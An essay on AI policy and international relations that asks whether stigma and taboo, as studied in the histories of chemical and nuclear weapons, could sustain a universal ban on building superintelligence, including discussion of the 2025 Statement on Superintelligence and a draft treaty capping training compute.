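# Stigma and taboo as supports for a universal ban on superintelligence

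## What is a weapons taboo, and what would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

A weapons taboo is a prohibition on a kind of weapon that people uphold partly out of shame. Law and fear of the enemy may also support the prohibition, but the taboo itself is the belief that a decent government does not violate it. Scholars of international relations have studied two such taboos at length, on chemical weapons and on nuclear weapons. Some governments have judged both weapons useful, but most still hold back from them, and much of the scholarly debate is about how far shame explains this restraint.

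Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Since October 2025 a campaign has asked for a prohibition on building it. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the organisation behind the campaign, also thinks it important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government steps in, according to Castanet's news report from the launch, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Weapons are the obvious place to look for evidence on how well stigma works.

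### Norms, stigma and taboos

A norm is a shared standard of how actors of a given kind ought to behave. For example, governments that want to count as civilised have norms about how they fight. Stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers the standing of an act, an object or anyone associated with it. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as shameful or unthinkable, not just disadvantageous. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, chose the word because political and military leaders were already using it about nuclear weapons. Her definition comes from anthropology, where a taboo concerns dangerous things that people will not do, say or touch, and they expect something awful to happen if somebody does.

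*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) mentions the Hindu taboo on eating beef, which illustrates how a taboo differs from other reasons for abstaining. Suppose four people go a year without beef. The first has never been able to afford it and is used to doing without, the second lives where a statute forbids it, and the third is afraid of what the neighbours would do. The fourth is a devout Hindu who has never weighed whether to eat it and would feel defiled by a mouthful. A pay rise, a repeal or a house move could lead the first three to start eating beef. The Hindu would still refuse, even when alone in another country where nobody would find out.

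All four behave identically, which is why Tannenwald insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. This also makes a weapons taboo hard to prove, because a government that does not use a weapon may be obeying a treaty, keeping up a habit of restraint, or fearing retaliation in kind.

Law is the easiest of these to tell apart from a taboo. When Tannenwald wrote in 2005 that many uses of nuclear weapons had become practically unthinkable, no treaty expressly outlawed their use. Habit is harder to tell apart. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* compares her view with that of another political scientist, T. V. Paul, who sees only a "tradition" of non-use. On Paul's account, leaders hold back because the consequences would be horrendous and their state's reputation would suffer. On Tannenwald's, they have at least in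 part stopped weighing the consequences.

One way to test whether fear of retaliation explains nuclear restraint is to look at a war in which the enemy could not retaliate in kind. Tannenwald's later book, also titled *The Nuclear Taboo*, opens with such a war, the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them either, although a small one dropped on troops in the desert would have been militarily useful and would have killed few civilians. This rules out fear of Iraqi nuclear retaliation, but it does not establish a taboo, because the United States and its allies had ample conventional forces and could win without nuclear weapons.

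Tannenwald examines records of what officials told one another. If only material factors mattered, they should have talked about escalation, military usefulness and the supply of bombs. If a taboo was at work, some of them should also have said that using the weapon was simply wrong, or that it was not the sort of thing their country does. She distinguishes between a taboo that works instrumentally, when officials who do not share it treat other people's revulsion as a drawback of using the weapon, and one that works substantively, when officials feel the revulsion themselves.

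Tannenwald notes that even officials who resented the taboo and wanted to be rid of it complained that it constrained them. This is a good reply to the objection that politicians invoked the taboo only to sound moral. It is a weaker reply to Paul, who can agree that the constraint was real and still attribute it to concern for reputation. Tannenwald claims that no explanation of non-use works without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it. The dispute continues, and the journal article *Nuclear Shibboleths* sorts the explanations into "rationalist" and "normative" camps and describes a recent wave of survey experiments and war games that test them against each other.

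### Three effects of a norm

Most people think of a norm as a restraint. Tannenwald distinguishes three effects, and the Gulf War supplies an example of each.

The norm's regulative effect is to restrain conduct that would otherwise go on. In 1990, for example, a senior US army planner opposed using nuclear weapons, arguing that the country would "lose the moral high ground".

A norm also has a constitutive effect on identity, because it defines what a respectable actor is. For example, John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that" when asked about small nuclear weapons.

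The permissive effect is awkward because a norm can make whatever it doesn't forbid look acceptable. Late in the war, the coalition used fuel-air explosives on Iraqi forces. Military officials had compared the blast from these weapons to a small nuclear explosion, but the coalition faced none of the stigma attached to nuclear weapons.

Each effect has a plausible counterpart for AI, though this is a guess based on the weapons cases. Regulative stigma deters developers by threatening their reputation, but a rich enough company or a frightened enough government may decide to accept the damage. Constitutive stigma would help supporters of a ban more, because serious laboratories would not want to be the kind of place that builds superintelligence. Supporters should worry about the permissive effect, because if only "superintelligence" is stigmatized, a system just short of it may start to look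 respectable by comparison, whatever harm it can do.

### What the ban would cover

What a ban would forbid therefore depends on how superintelligence is defined, and its opponents do not all define it the same way. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks". A machine that outperformed everyone at most cognitive tasks but failed at many others would be superintelligent under the announcement's definition but not under the Statement's.

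Popular usage is looser still. In autumn 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, reported a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that superintelligence "is arriving". It had to explain that he did not mean AI in general, which is how President Trump uses the word. This ambiguity matters more for a taboo than for a statute, because lawyers can work with a three-page definition. Tannenwald describes the nuclear taboo as a "bright line" norm, meaning that everyone can see when somebody has crossed it. Nobody has yet drawn such a clear line around superintelligence.

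The institute released the Statement on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its thirty words call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which should stay in place until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. The text exempts no one, but it does not specify who would impose the prohibition, who would judge whether a consensus exists, or what would happen to a violator.

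The signatories are a deliberately unusual mix. Hardin lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI; the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson; and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Prince Harry, Meghan and several Nobel laureates also signed. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

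The signatories do not agree on what they signed. Russell wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because a prohibition with conditions for lifting it means "not yet", whereas a taboo usually means "never". Someone who would welcome superintelligence in 2050, once scientists were satisfied that it was safe, cannot think it disgraceful in itself, but can think it disgraceful to build it now, without an answer on safety and without asking anyone. Tegmark's phrase fits this reading, since he wants to stigmatise the race.

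The Statement also does not cover all AI. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) warns against summarising the Statement as a prohibition of all AI applications, and against confusing it with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 declaration that had 1,386 AI company employees among its signatories in early October. Those employees want the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI, but they do not ask for a prohibition.

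*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out what a ban could forbid in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. Their draft limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable by other routes, and it forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (a leading AI chip of 2025, at about $500,000 for the sixteen) outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI.

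The limit is low enough that a company would break the agreement by training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the draft's own figures and which nobody thinks is superintelligent. Scher and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. That may be sensible engineering, but it means the ban would forbid things that nobody could be expected to find shameful. It is much easier to imagine disgrace attaching to a company that set out to build a machine nobody could control than to a company with a seventeenth chip. Presumably law would have to govern the steps toward superintelligence, while any stigma that formed would attach to the goal of building it.

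### Who the ban would bind

A universal ban places the same duties on every party, with no exceptions, while a tiered regime lets some named parties keep or develop what it denies to others. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is universal in this sense; the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, is tiered. Scher and colleagues would apply the same limits to everyone but give votes unequally, since the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that governs the agreement. They argue that a halt must reach all countries, because if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. This supports covering every country, but it doesn't show that every country should have the same duties, since a tiered regime could also cover the whole world.

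### Four differences between weapons and superintelligence

The nuclear taboo is against using nuclear weapons. For decades it has coexisted with an arrangement under which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states may lawfully possess the weapons and prepare to use them, pending disarmament. Evidence that leaders are ashamed to use a nuclear weapon is therefore weak evidence that they would be ashamed to build one. A ban on superintelligence would have to condemn building it, because the ban's supporters fear that by the time anyone used it, it would be too late.

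The bomb also existed before anyone condemned it. Tannenwald finds no nuclear taboo in 1945; it developed later, among people who knew what had happened to Hiroshima. A ban on superintelligence would be adopted before superintelligence existed, so its supporters have to make people recoil from something that has only been predicted.

A stigma against superintelligence would also have to hold against a product that customers want and investors are paying for. Tannenwald writes of the pull that an "ultimate weapon" exerts on national leaders, but nobody expected nerve gas to be useful for medicine or accounting. The preamble to the Statement opens by acknowledging that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and it notes that many leading AI companies have made superintelligence their stated goal. The stigma would need to avoid discrediting the useful AI that most of the signatories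 say they want to keep.

The last difference is that a violation of a superintelligence ban might leave nobody to respond to it. After a government gasses a town, other governments can still condemn it, punish it and repair the norm. Scher and colleagues hold that a misaligned superintelligence, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could permanently disempower humanity and would plausibly lead to its extinction. If they are right, stigma would have to prevent the violation, because there might be no chance to shame the violator afterward. If they are wrong, a violation would be more like the use of a banned weapon, and the weapons record would be a better guide. Much of the case for a ban as strict as theirs rests on this claim. One of the claim's main supports is the difficulty of making such a system safe, and for that they offer only what they call general intuitions in the paper.

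Given those differences, could stigma help sustain a ban on superintelligence, and would the ban have to apply to everyone for that to work? The weapons cases don't offer an obvious answer to the second question. The nuclear taboo took hold while five states were allowed to own nuclear weapons, which suggests that stigma can coexist with unequal rules. But the stigma attaches to using the weapons, and that taboo applies to every state, including those five.

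## How did chemical weapons come to be condemned apart from other weapons?

The taboo on chemical weapons also developed under unequal rules. The first treaty against gas shells, in 1899, protected only the states that had joined it. For decades afterwards, European and American governments objected much less to gas when its victims were Ethiopian, Chinese or Iranian. A treaty with the same duties for every party came only in 1993, long after the stigma had formed.

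Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, traced this history in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and the book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). *Norms and Deterrence*, a chapter he wrote with Tannenwald, compares the chemical taboo with the nuclear one. Price uses "genealogy" in a sense he takes from Nietzsche, to mean a history of a moral rule that doesn't assume the rule exists because it is sensible. He thinks the chemical taboo owes a lot to luck, which he calls contingency, and that nothing about gas required people to find it more shameful than high explosive.

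### A ban on a weapon nobody had

According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, Russia called the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 because it was an agrarian country that feared how industry was changing weapons. Most of its proposals to freeze weapons technology failed. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* records that the delegates rejected limits on field guns and high explosives. Russia was the only great power to vote for restricting automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted.

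Gas shells were an exception. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". States could still make and stockpile the shells, and the declaration didn't cover gas released by other means. It applied only to wars between parties, and it lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side.

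In an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Price calls the ban on gas shells "almost a throwaway". No army had such shells, so the delegates weren't giving anything up.

The United States refused anyway. Captain Crozier, one of its delegates, told the conference that limits on military inventions did not help the cause of peace. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chemical Warfare* (1936) recounts that another delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that people had protested against the musket too, and armies had kept it. Mahan also thought that choking men with gas was no worse than drowning them with a torpedo. His argument was good, and on the evidence of 1899 it was reasonable to expect that armies would keep gas as well. Yet refusing already drew some disapproval. Price found a member of the American delegation complaining that others were inclined "to attach odium"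 to its position.

New weapons usually provoke an outcry and then become normal, as Price shows with the crossbow, the first firearms and the submarine. With gas, the condemnation came before the weapon, and Price and Tannenwald suggest that this is the main reason the taboo succeeded.

An early ban is not enough by itself, though. The same conference also prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, four years before the Wright brothers flew, but this did not lead to a taboo on bombing from the air. One difference is that Crozier persuaded the delegates to limit the balloon ban to five years, in case inventors made balloons more accurate. The gas ban had no expiry date, so it was still in force when chemists became able to make the weapons it prohibited.

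### Gas in the trenches

In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied lines. Because they fired no shells, they did not breach the wording of the Declaration. The Germans also disputed its premise, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with howitzers. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, and BackStory cites an estimate that 40% of artillery shells were chemical by the end of the war. The usual estimates are that gas killed about 90,000 people, roughly one in a hundred of the military dead, and injured more than a million.

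The Declaration had some effect on how armies introduced the new shells. France at first forbade its troops to fire shells containing phosgene or prussic acid, and it allowed the phosgene shells only in February 1916, when the situation at Verdun looked critical. The director of the French chemical services later claimed that France had held such shells back until Germany fired something equally toxic. Price reports this but warns that postwar accounts may be unreliable.

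Soldiers disagreed about whether gas was the worst thing in the trenches. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) contrasts Wilfred Owen's poem about a gas attack with *All Quiet on the Western Front*, where gas is one misery among many and the tank is the greater horror. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart survived a gas attack and later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) describes both sides as ending up embracing gas despite their distaste for it.

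This is a problem for the view, which Price and Tannenwald attribute to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum, that people condemn gas because they have an inborn horror of it. But Price also records in his notes that the 1899 conference banned poison, as distinct from gas shells, without any real discussion, because nobody thought the rule needed defending. People who wanted to condemn gas could draw on this much older taboo against poison, whether or not it was inborn.

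### From a scare to the Geneva Protocol

After the war, gas could easily have become an ordinary weapon. Price and Tannenwald think its promoters helped prevent this by exaggerating how deadly it was. American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both frightened the public with stories about what gas would do in the next war. In 1921 a *New York Times* headline, based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, announced that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. In fact, troops could defend themselves against gas better than against the other new weapons of the period. Opponents of gas repeated the stories, and when the promoters began playing down the danger, it was too late to change the public's mind. In 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's dislike of gas on hysteria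 and propaganda, much of which had come from the promoters of gas.

The scare put gas on the agenda of the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts advised the delegates to treat gas like high explosive, forbidding its use against cities and allowing it against troops. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, overrode the experts and proposed banning it altogether. The other delegates agreed, partly because they thought they were only repeating older bans and partly because the clause wouldn't stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. France declined to ratify the treaty because of its submarine rules, and the treaty never came into force.

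The clause survived nonetheless, and in 1925 a conference in Geneva on the arms trade used it as the basis for the Geneva Protocol. The conference doubted that it had the authority to create a new rule, so it claimed to be restating an old one. The Protocol describes gas warfare as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" (quoted in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2026). Each treaty thus cited earlier ones as proof that the world had already condemned these weapons, and the first of those treaties was a promise about a shell that nobody had built.

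The Protocol was weak by modern standards. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* notes that the treaty bans using chemical and bacteriological weapons but not making or stockpiling them, and has no inspections. Many states also reserved the right to retaliate. France, for example, held itself bound only towards other parties, and only while the enemy and its allies complied. In practice, the parties had promised one another not to use gas first. Every great power except the United States and Japan ratified before the Second World War, according to FAS, and the United States waited until 1975.

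### A line around the whole category

Senator David Reed made the best case against the Protocol when the US Senate debated it in the 1920s. He complained that it would stop American soldiers from blinding an enemy "for an hour or so" and force them to use bayonets and shrapnel instead. His logic was right, because the rule takes no account of how much harm a particular use does or what the army will do instead.

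Price points out that people in this period judged gas differently from other weapons. They condemned other weapons for particular uses, such as shelling civilians or firing on shipwrecked sailors, but they treated any use of gas as a scandal, even against soldiers in a trench. Such a rule is simple to apply, because nobody has to establish how many people suffered to decide that an army has broken it. The drawback is the permissive effect that Tannenwald describes. Once gas is in a special category, other weapons become "conventional", a word that Price finds "sort of soothing" considering what explosives do to people.

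What counts as a chemical weapon has also changed. The United States used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam but denied that this was chemical warfare and argued that the Protocol did not cover them. Napalm is an incendiary and falls outside the ban, but Price notes that it has largely disappeared from battlefields because of the controversy over its use in Vietnam.

### Who counted as civilised

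Reed's example of an enemy was "the next savage race" that America might fight. The early laws of war took the distinction between "civilized" and "savage" enemies for granted. At The Hague in 1899, a Dutch delegate tried to win British support for a ban on expanding bullets by pointing out that it would bind Britain only towards other parties, so Britain could still use the bullets in what he called savage warfare. The gas Declaration also bound its parties only towards one another.

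Price argues that the word "civilised" strengthened the taboo in Europe and weakened it everywhere else. A government that used gas against another European power would lose its standing among civilised nations, but the same standard did not apply in colonial wars. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation, rather than that gas was humane, as Germany had argued in 1915.

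The clearest evidence is a comparison in Price's notes. Other governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. In Spain in 1936, a report of tear gas and the rebels' boast that they had gas too were enough for Britain to send diplomats with a warning. The treaty text can't explain the difference. Britain cared more about where the gas might be used, and probably about how close that was to Britain.

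### Why armies held back in the Second World War

After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, many people expected the next European war to be a gas war. Japan used gas in China and Germany used it to murder prisoners in concentration camps, but the Allies and the Axis did not use it against each other on the battlefield. There are at least three other explanations for this restraint, so Price has to show that the taboo contributed to it.

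Fear of retaliation is the strongest alternative explanation for why armies have refrained from using gas, and Price accepts that it was largely what restrained Hitler. But it doesn't explain American restraint in the Pacific, where, according to Price and Tannenwald, the United States had no chemical retaliation to fear from Japan. Nor does it explain why the French did not use gas in Algeria, or the Americans lethal gas in Vietnam. Price and Tannenwald also ask why the prospect of being gassed should have deterred anyone more than the prospect of being firebombed, which deterred nobody. They acknowledge, though, that since the First World War armies have used gas only against enemies who couldn't reply in kind, which favours deterrence. Deterrence seems to explain why enemies who could retaliate were spared, but it can't explain why most of those who couldn't were spared too.

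Military opinion on the usefulness of gas was divided, which counts against the second explanation, that gas was never much use. When Japanese soldiers were dug into caves on the Pacific islands, the US general Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". Price adds that most new weapons have faults which armies gradually correct, and that the taboo interrupted this process for gas. Development didn't stop completely, since German chemists discovered nerve agents in the 1930s, but no army used them on the battlefield in the Second World War.

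The third explanation is that the armies were unprepared. Price and Tannenwald agree but argue that the taboo was part of the reason. President Roosevelt disapproved of gas, so American officers struggled to get money for it. The Germans also neglected gas, and Price cites a postwar German account as evidence that the legal ban was partly responsible. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on the habits and culture of the armed forces. Price and Tannenwald answer that soldiers often resist new weapons but rarely end up abstaining from them entirely.

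These replies show that the taboo made some difference, though not how much. Price and Tannenwald call it a necessary condition for the pattern of non-use. They decline to say what percentage it explains, because they think fear and unpreparedness would have mattered less if gas had not already carried a stigma. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to refute. They also admit that they didn't study weapons that escaped a taboo, which would have been the obvious way to test it.

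The restraint might not have lasted if the war had continued. In 1945 General George Marshall proposed using gas against the Japanese. Roosevelt had died by then, and Price doubts that President Truman shared his dislike of gas. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall's proposal to argue that a taboo restrains individuals less when it conflicts with another norm they hold.

Whatever its causes, the restraint became an argument for condemning gas. When US senators discussed Iraq's gas attacks decades later, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler hadn't used it, though Price notes that nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

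### Iraq and the poor man's bomb

Iraq used gas against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. It admitted nothing until the last year of the war with Iran, when it pleaded self-defence and said that it supported the general rule against chemical weapons. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told an audience, "You are living on a civilized continent." This was the old European excuse that the rule applied only among civilized nations, now used by a country that Europeans had left out of that group.

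Western governments reacted feebly at the time, but the reputation of chemical weapons was already changing. In 1899 people had feared them as a future weapon of the strong, whereas by the 1980s American politicians were calling them "the poor man's atomic bomb". Several Arab governments took up the comparison and asked why they should give up gas while Israel and the great powers kept real atomic bombs.

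Arab governments defended the right to possess chemical weapons as a deterrent, which Price describes as turning the language of the powerful against them. The argument failed. By the end of 2013, only six states were still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, and having chemical weapons had become the mark of a pariah. The taboo may have suited countries that could afford better weapons, and Price himself lists "good old-fashioned power politics" among its causes. But even the Arab governments that defended possession did not claim that using chemical weapons was acceptable.

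### Syria, Ukraine and what denial proves

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people, by the figure Price uses. President Obama threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Some commentators asked why these deaths should count for more than the 100,000 before them. Price replied that no country had been considering intervention before the gas attack, so the taboo had not distracted anyone from a better response.

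Price also claimed that the attack in Syria was strengthening the norm. Both sides denied using gas, which implied that no respectable government could admit to it, and the outcry was far louder than the one over Iraq's use of gas. He was relying on the scholars Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie's argument that breaking a norm doesn't invalidate it, and that its survival depends on how the violator justifies itself and how others respond. He did not expect a "stampede of would-be violators."

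No rush to use chemical weapons followed, but the attacks in Syria continued. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Convention, later blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. They also blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Syria's punishment was light. The United States fired missiles at it in 2017 and struck it again with Britain and France in 2018, and Syria lost its voting rights in the OPCW in 2021. President Assad's government never admitted to the attacks and stayed in power until December 2024.

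In Ukraine, the accusations mostly concern less lethal agents. The United States said in May 2024 that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had used tear gas as a weapon, which the Convention forbids. The OPCW has since found tear gas in samples from the front but has not said who used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence reported that Russia was increasing its use of chemical weapons. Russia denies using them and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

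The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* calls the use of these weapons "disturbingly pedestrian", and Price's argument from denial doesn't really answer this. A government that denies a gas attack shows that it expects others to condemn it, but it may feel no shame and may be lying only because it fears a missile strike. Denial is therefore decent evidence that the standard survives, but not that it restrains anyone. Since 1915 no government has used lethal gas openly and argued, as Germany did, that there was nothing especially wrong with it. If one did, it would be a much worse sign for the taboo than another denial.

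The need to deny chemical attacks may also limit what violators do. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses and police use tear gas for riot control, so both are easier to explain away than a large sarin attack. If this is why Syria so often used chlorine, the taboo was still reducing the scale of the attacks. But Syria may equally have used it because it was cheap and available. Either way, the taboo is eroding for the milder agents, where Senator Reed thought the ban made least sense and where other governments find it easiest to do nothing.

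## What does the nuclear taboo forbid, and how strong is it?

In June 1945, some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb wrote the Franck report, which argued against dropping it on Japan. They hoped the bomb would become as unusable as poison gas had, and the report suggested that public disapproval might bring this about. When news of radiation deaths later came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, played down the evidence. Tannenwald thinks they worried that people would class the bomb with poison gas.

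A taboo on nuclear weapons eventually developed, but it is narrower than the one on poison gas. It forbids only using nuclear weapons first, so it doesn't cover owning them or using them to respond to a nuclear attack.

### Who stigmatised the bomb

War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* cites a 1945 poll in which only 4.5% of Americans opposed using the atomic bomb on Japan. Five times as many wished that President Truman had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender.

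Truman had doubts about the atomic bomb before the public did. The day after Nagasaki he halted further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he put the bombs under a civilian commission instead of the armed forces, and defended this by saying that something used to wipe out women and children "isn't a military weapon". In 1948 a UN commission officially put atomic bombs in the same category as radioactive weapons and lethal chemical and biological weapons, calling them all weapons of mass destruction.

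Fallout did more to turn the public against the bomb. By July 1953 scientists had found milk products contaminated with strontium-90, a radioactive by-product of nuclear tests that can cause cancer. The first big hydrogen bomb tests followed, and a protest movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Tannenwald credits the movement with changing how people saw the bomb, from a very large explosive to something closer to a poison. From the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters they opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did.

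The Soviet Union helped build the taboo for its own reasons. It regularly proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons while it was building them, and in 1950 a communist-led peace council launched a petition against the bomb that 500 million people signed. American officials considered the Soviet proposals propaganda, with some justification. But both superpowers wanted to look peaceful, so they had to keep attending disarmament talks, which kept nuclear weapons under discussion. From 1961, nonaligned states used their numbers in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity.

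The US government spent most of the 1950s trying to stop the taboo from taking hold. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, campaigned against what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. His case had some merit, since engineers were making nuclear weapons small enough for a battlefield and the Allies had already destroyed whole cities with ordinary bombs. In October 1953 the administration decided to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and NATO adopted a plan to use them first against a Soviet invasion. But the campaign failed, and by August 1958 Eisenhower was telling his advisers that the new bombs, though tremendously powerful, were less powerful than world opinion.

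The strongest state opposed the nuclear taboo and lost, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that international norms simply serve the strongest states. The history also shows that people can come to condemn a weapon after using it and cheering its use, whereas people condemned gas shells before any existed. Still, the campaigners had the support of a rival superpower and could point to radioactive fallout in milk. They may also have been lucky. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

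### Korea and the secret minutes

The Korean War is the most useful of Tannenwald's four cases because the United States fought it under two presidents with opposite feelings about the bomb. Deterrence was also weak. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States with it, and neither North Korea nor China had one.

In late 1950 Chinese troops entered the war and threatened to drive the Americans and their allies out of Korea. Truman's top military advisers gave practical reasons for not using the atomic bomb. The stockpile was small and Europe might need it, Korea offered few good targets, and a bomb that failed to win the battle would no longer frighten anyone. If these were the only reasons on record, they would explain why the bomb wasn't used without any need for a taboo.

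But officials also discussed what other people would think. A State Department officer warned that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than a conventional one, the world would react to it differently, because it saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. Diplomats reported complaints that Americans would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

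Truman seems to have felt the revulsion himself, and later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea from 1951, later called using nuclear weapons for anything short of retaliation or national survival "the ultimate in immorality". Such recollections are weaker evidence than they look, because in April 1951 Ridgway had received authority to launch an atomic strike if China made a major air attack from outside Korea.

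The records from 1953 are better evidence of the taboo. By then the stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, battlefield weapons were available, and the new president had no moral objection to them. Eisenhower told his advisers that the bomb was "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and cheaper than the alternatives. Although the material obstacles had shrunk, the minutes of the National Security Council for 31 March show him and Dulles agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The government kept that admission secret until December 1996.

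Tannenwald makes good use of these minutes. The two men were talking privately to colleagues, so they weren't trying to sound moral. They also appeared far more concerned about public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. If deterrence had been the main restraint, they should have been more concerned about retaliation.

In May 1953, however, the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, to take effect the following year if peace talks collapsed. As one general outlined it, American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and would then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan would have broken both the chemical and the nuclear taboo. The president was preparing to accept the political damage of using the bomb, but China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody had to decide whether to carry out the plan.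 Tannenwald accepts that the United States avoided using the bomb partly because China settled when it did. She claims only that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and bought time, which seems about right.

Even the practical objections to using the bomb in Korea may have come partly from an unwillingness to use it. Tannenwald noticed that officers who wanted to use it tended to find suitable targets, while those who opposed it found none. In 1951, a research group advising the army reported plenty of large targets but found that almost no troops had trained for atomic warfare. Tannenwald traces some of this unreadiness to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as a normal weapon. Her explanation is plausible, but like Price's account of unpreparedness for gas, it makes the theory hard to refute.

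### Vietnam and the Gulf

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although its opponent had none. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with this restraint. Officials did fear a wider war with China, but several of them also thought that using the bomb was wrong. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, even though official policy at the time was to threaten first use in Europe.

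In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist and one of the few enthusiasts for using nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. One would use a small nuclear explosion above the battlefield to fire metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. In another version, the explosion would happen in the United States. The planners unanimously opposed all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion set off in war, whatever it did and wherever it happened.

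This comes close to an experiment, because Cohen had removed most of the harm and the objection remained. The objection looks like a devout Hindu's refusal to touch beef at any price. But the planners may instead have worried that any nuclear explosion in war would make the next one easier. That worry is a calculation about consequences, and it would apply equally to Cohen's less harmful version.

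In 1969, President Nixon's administration planned a massive escalation of the Vietnam War called Duck Hook, possibly including nuclear attacks on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he probably did not believe that using nuclear weapons was wrong, and held back because others believed it. She sees little reason to think he would have refrained if he could have used them in secret, the way he bombed Cambodia.

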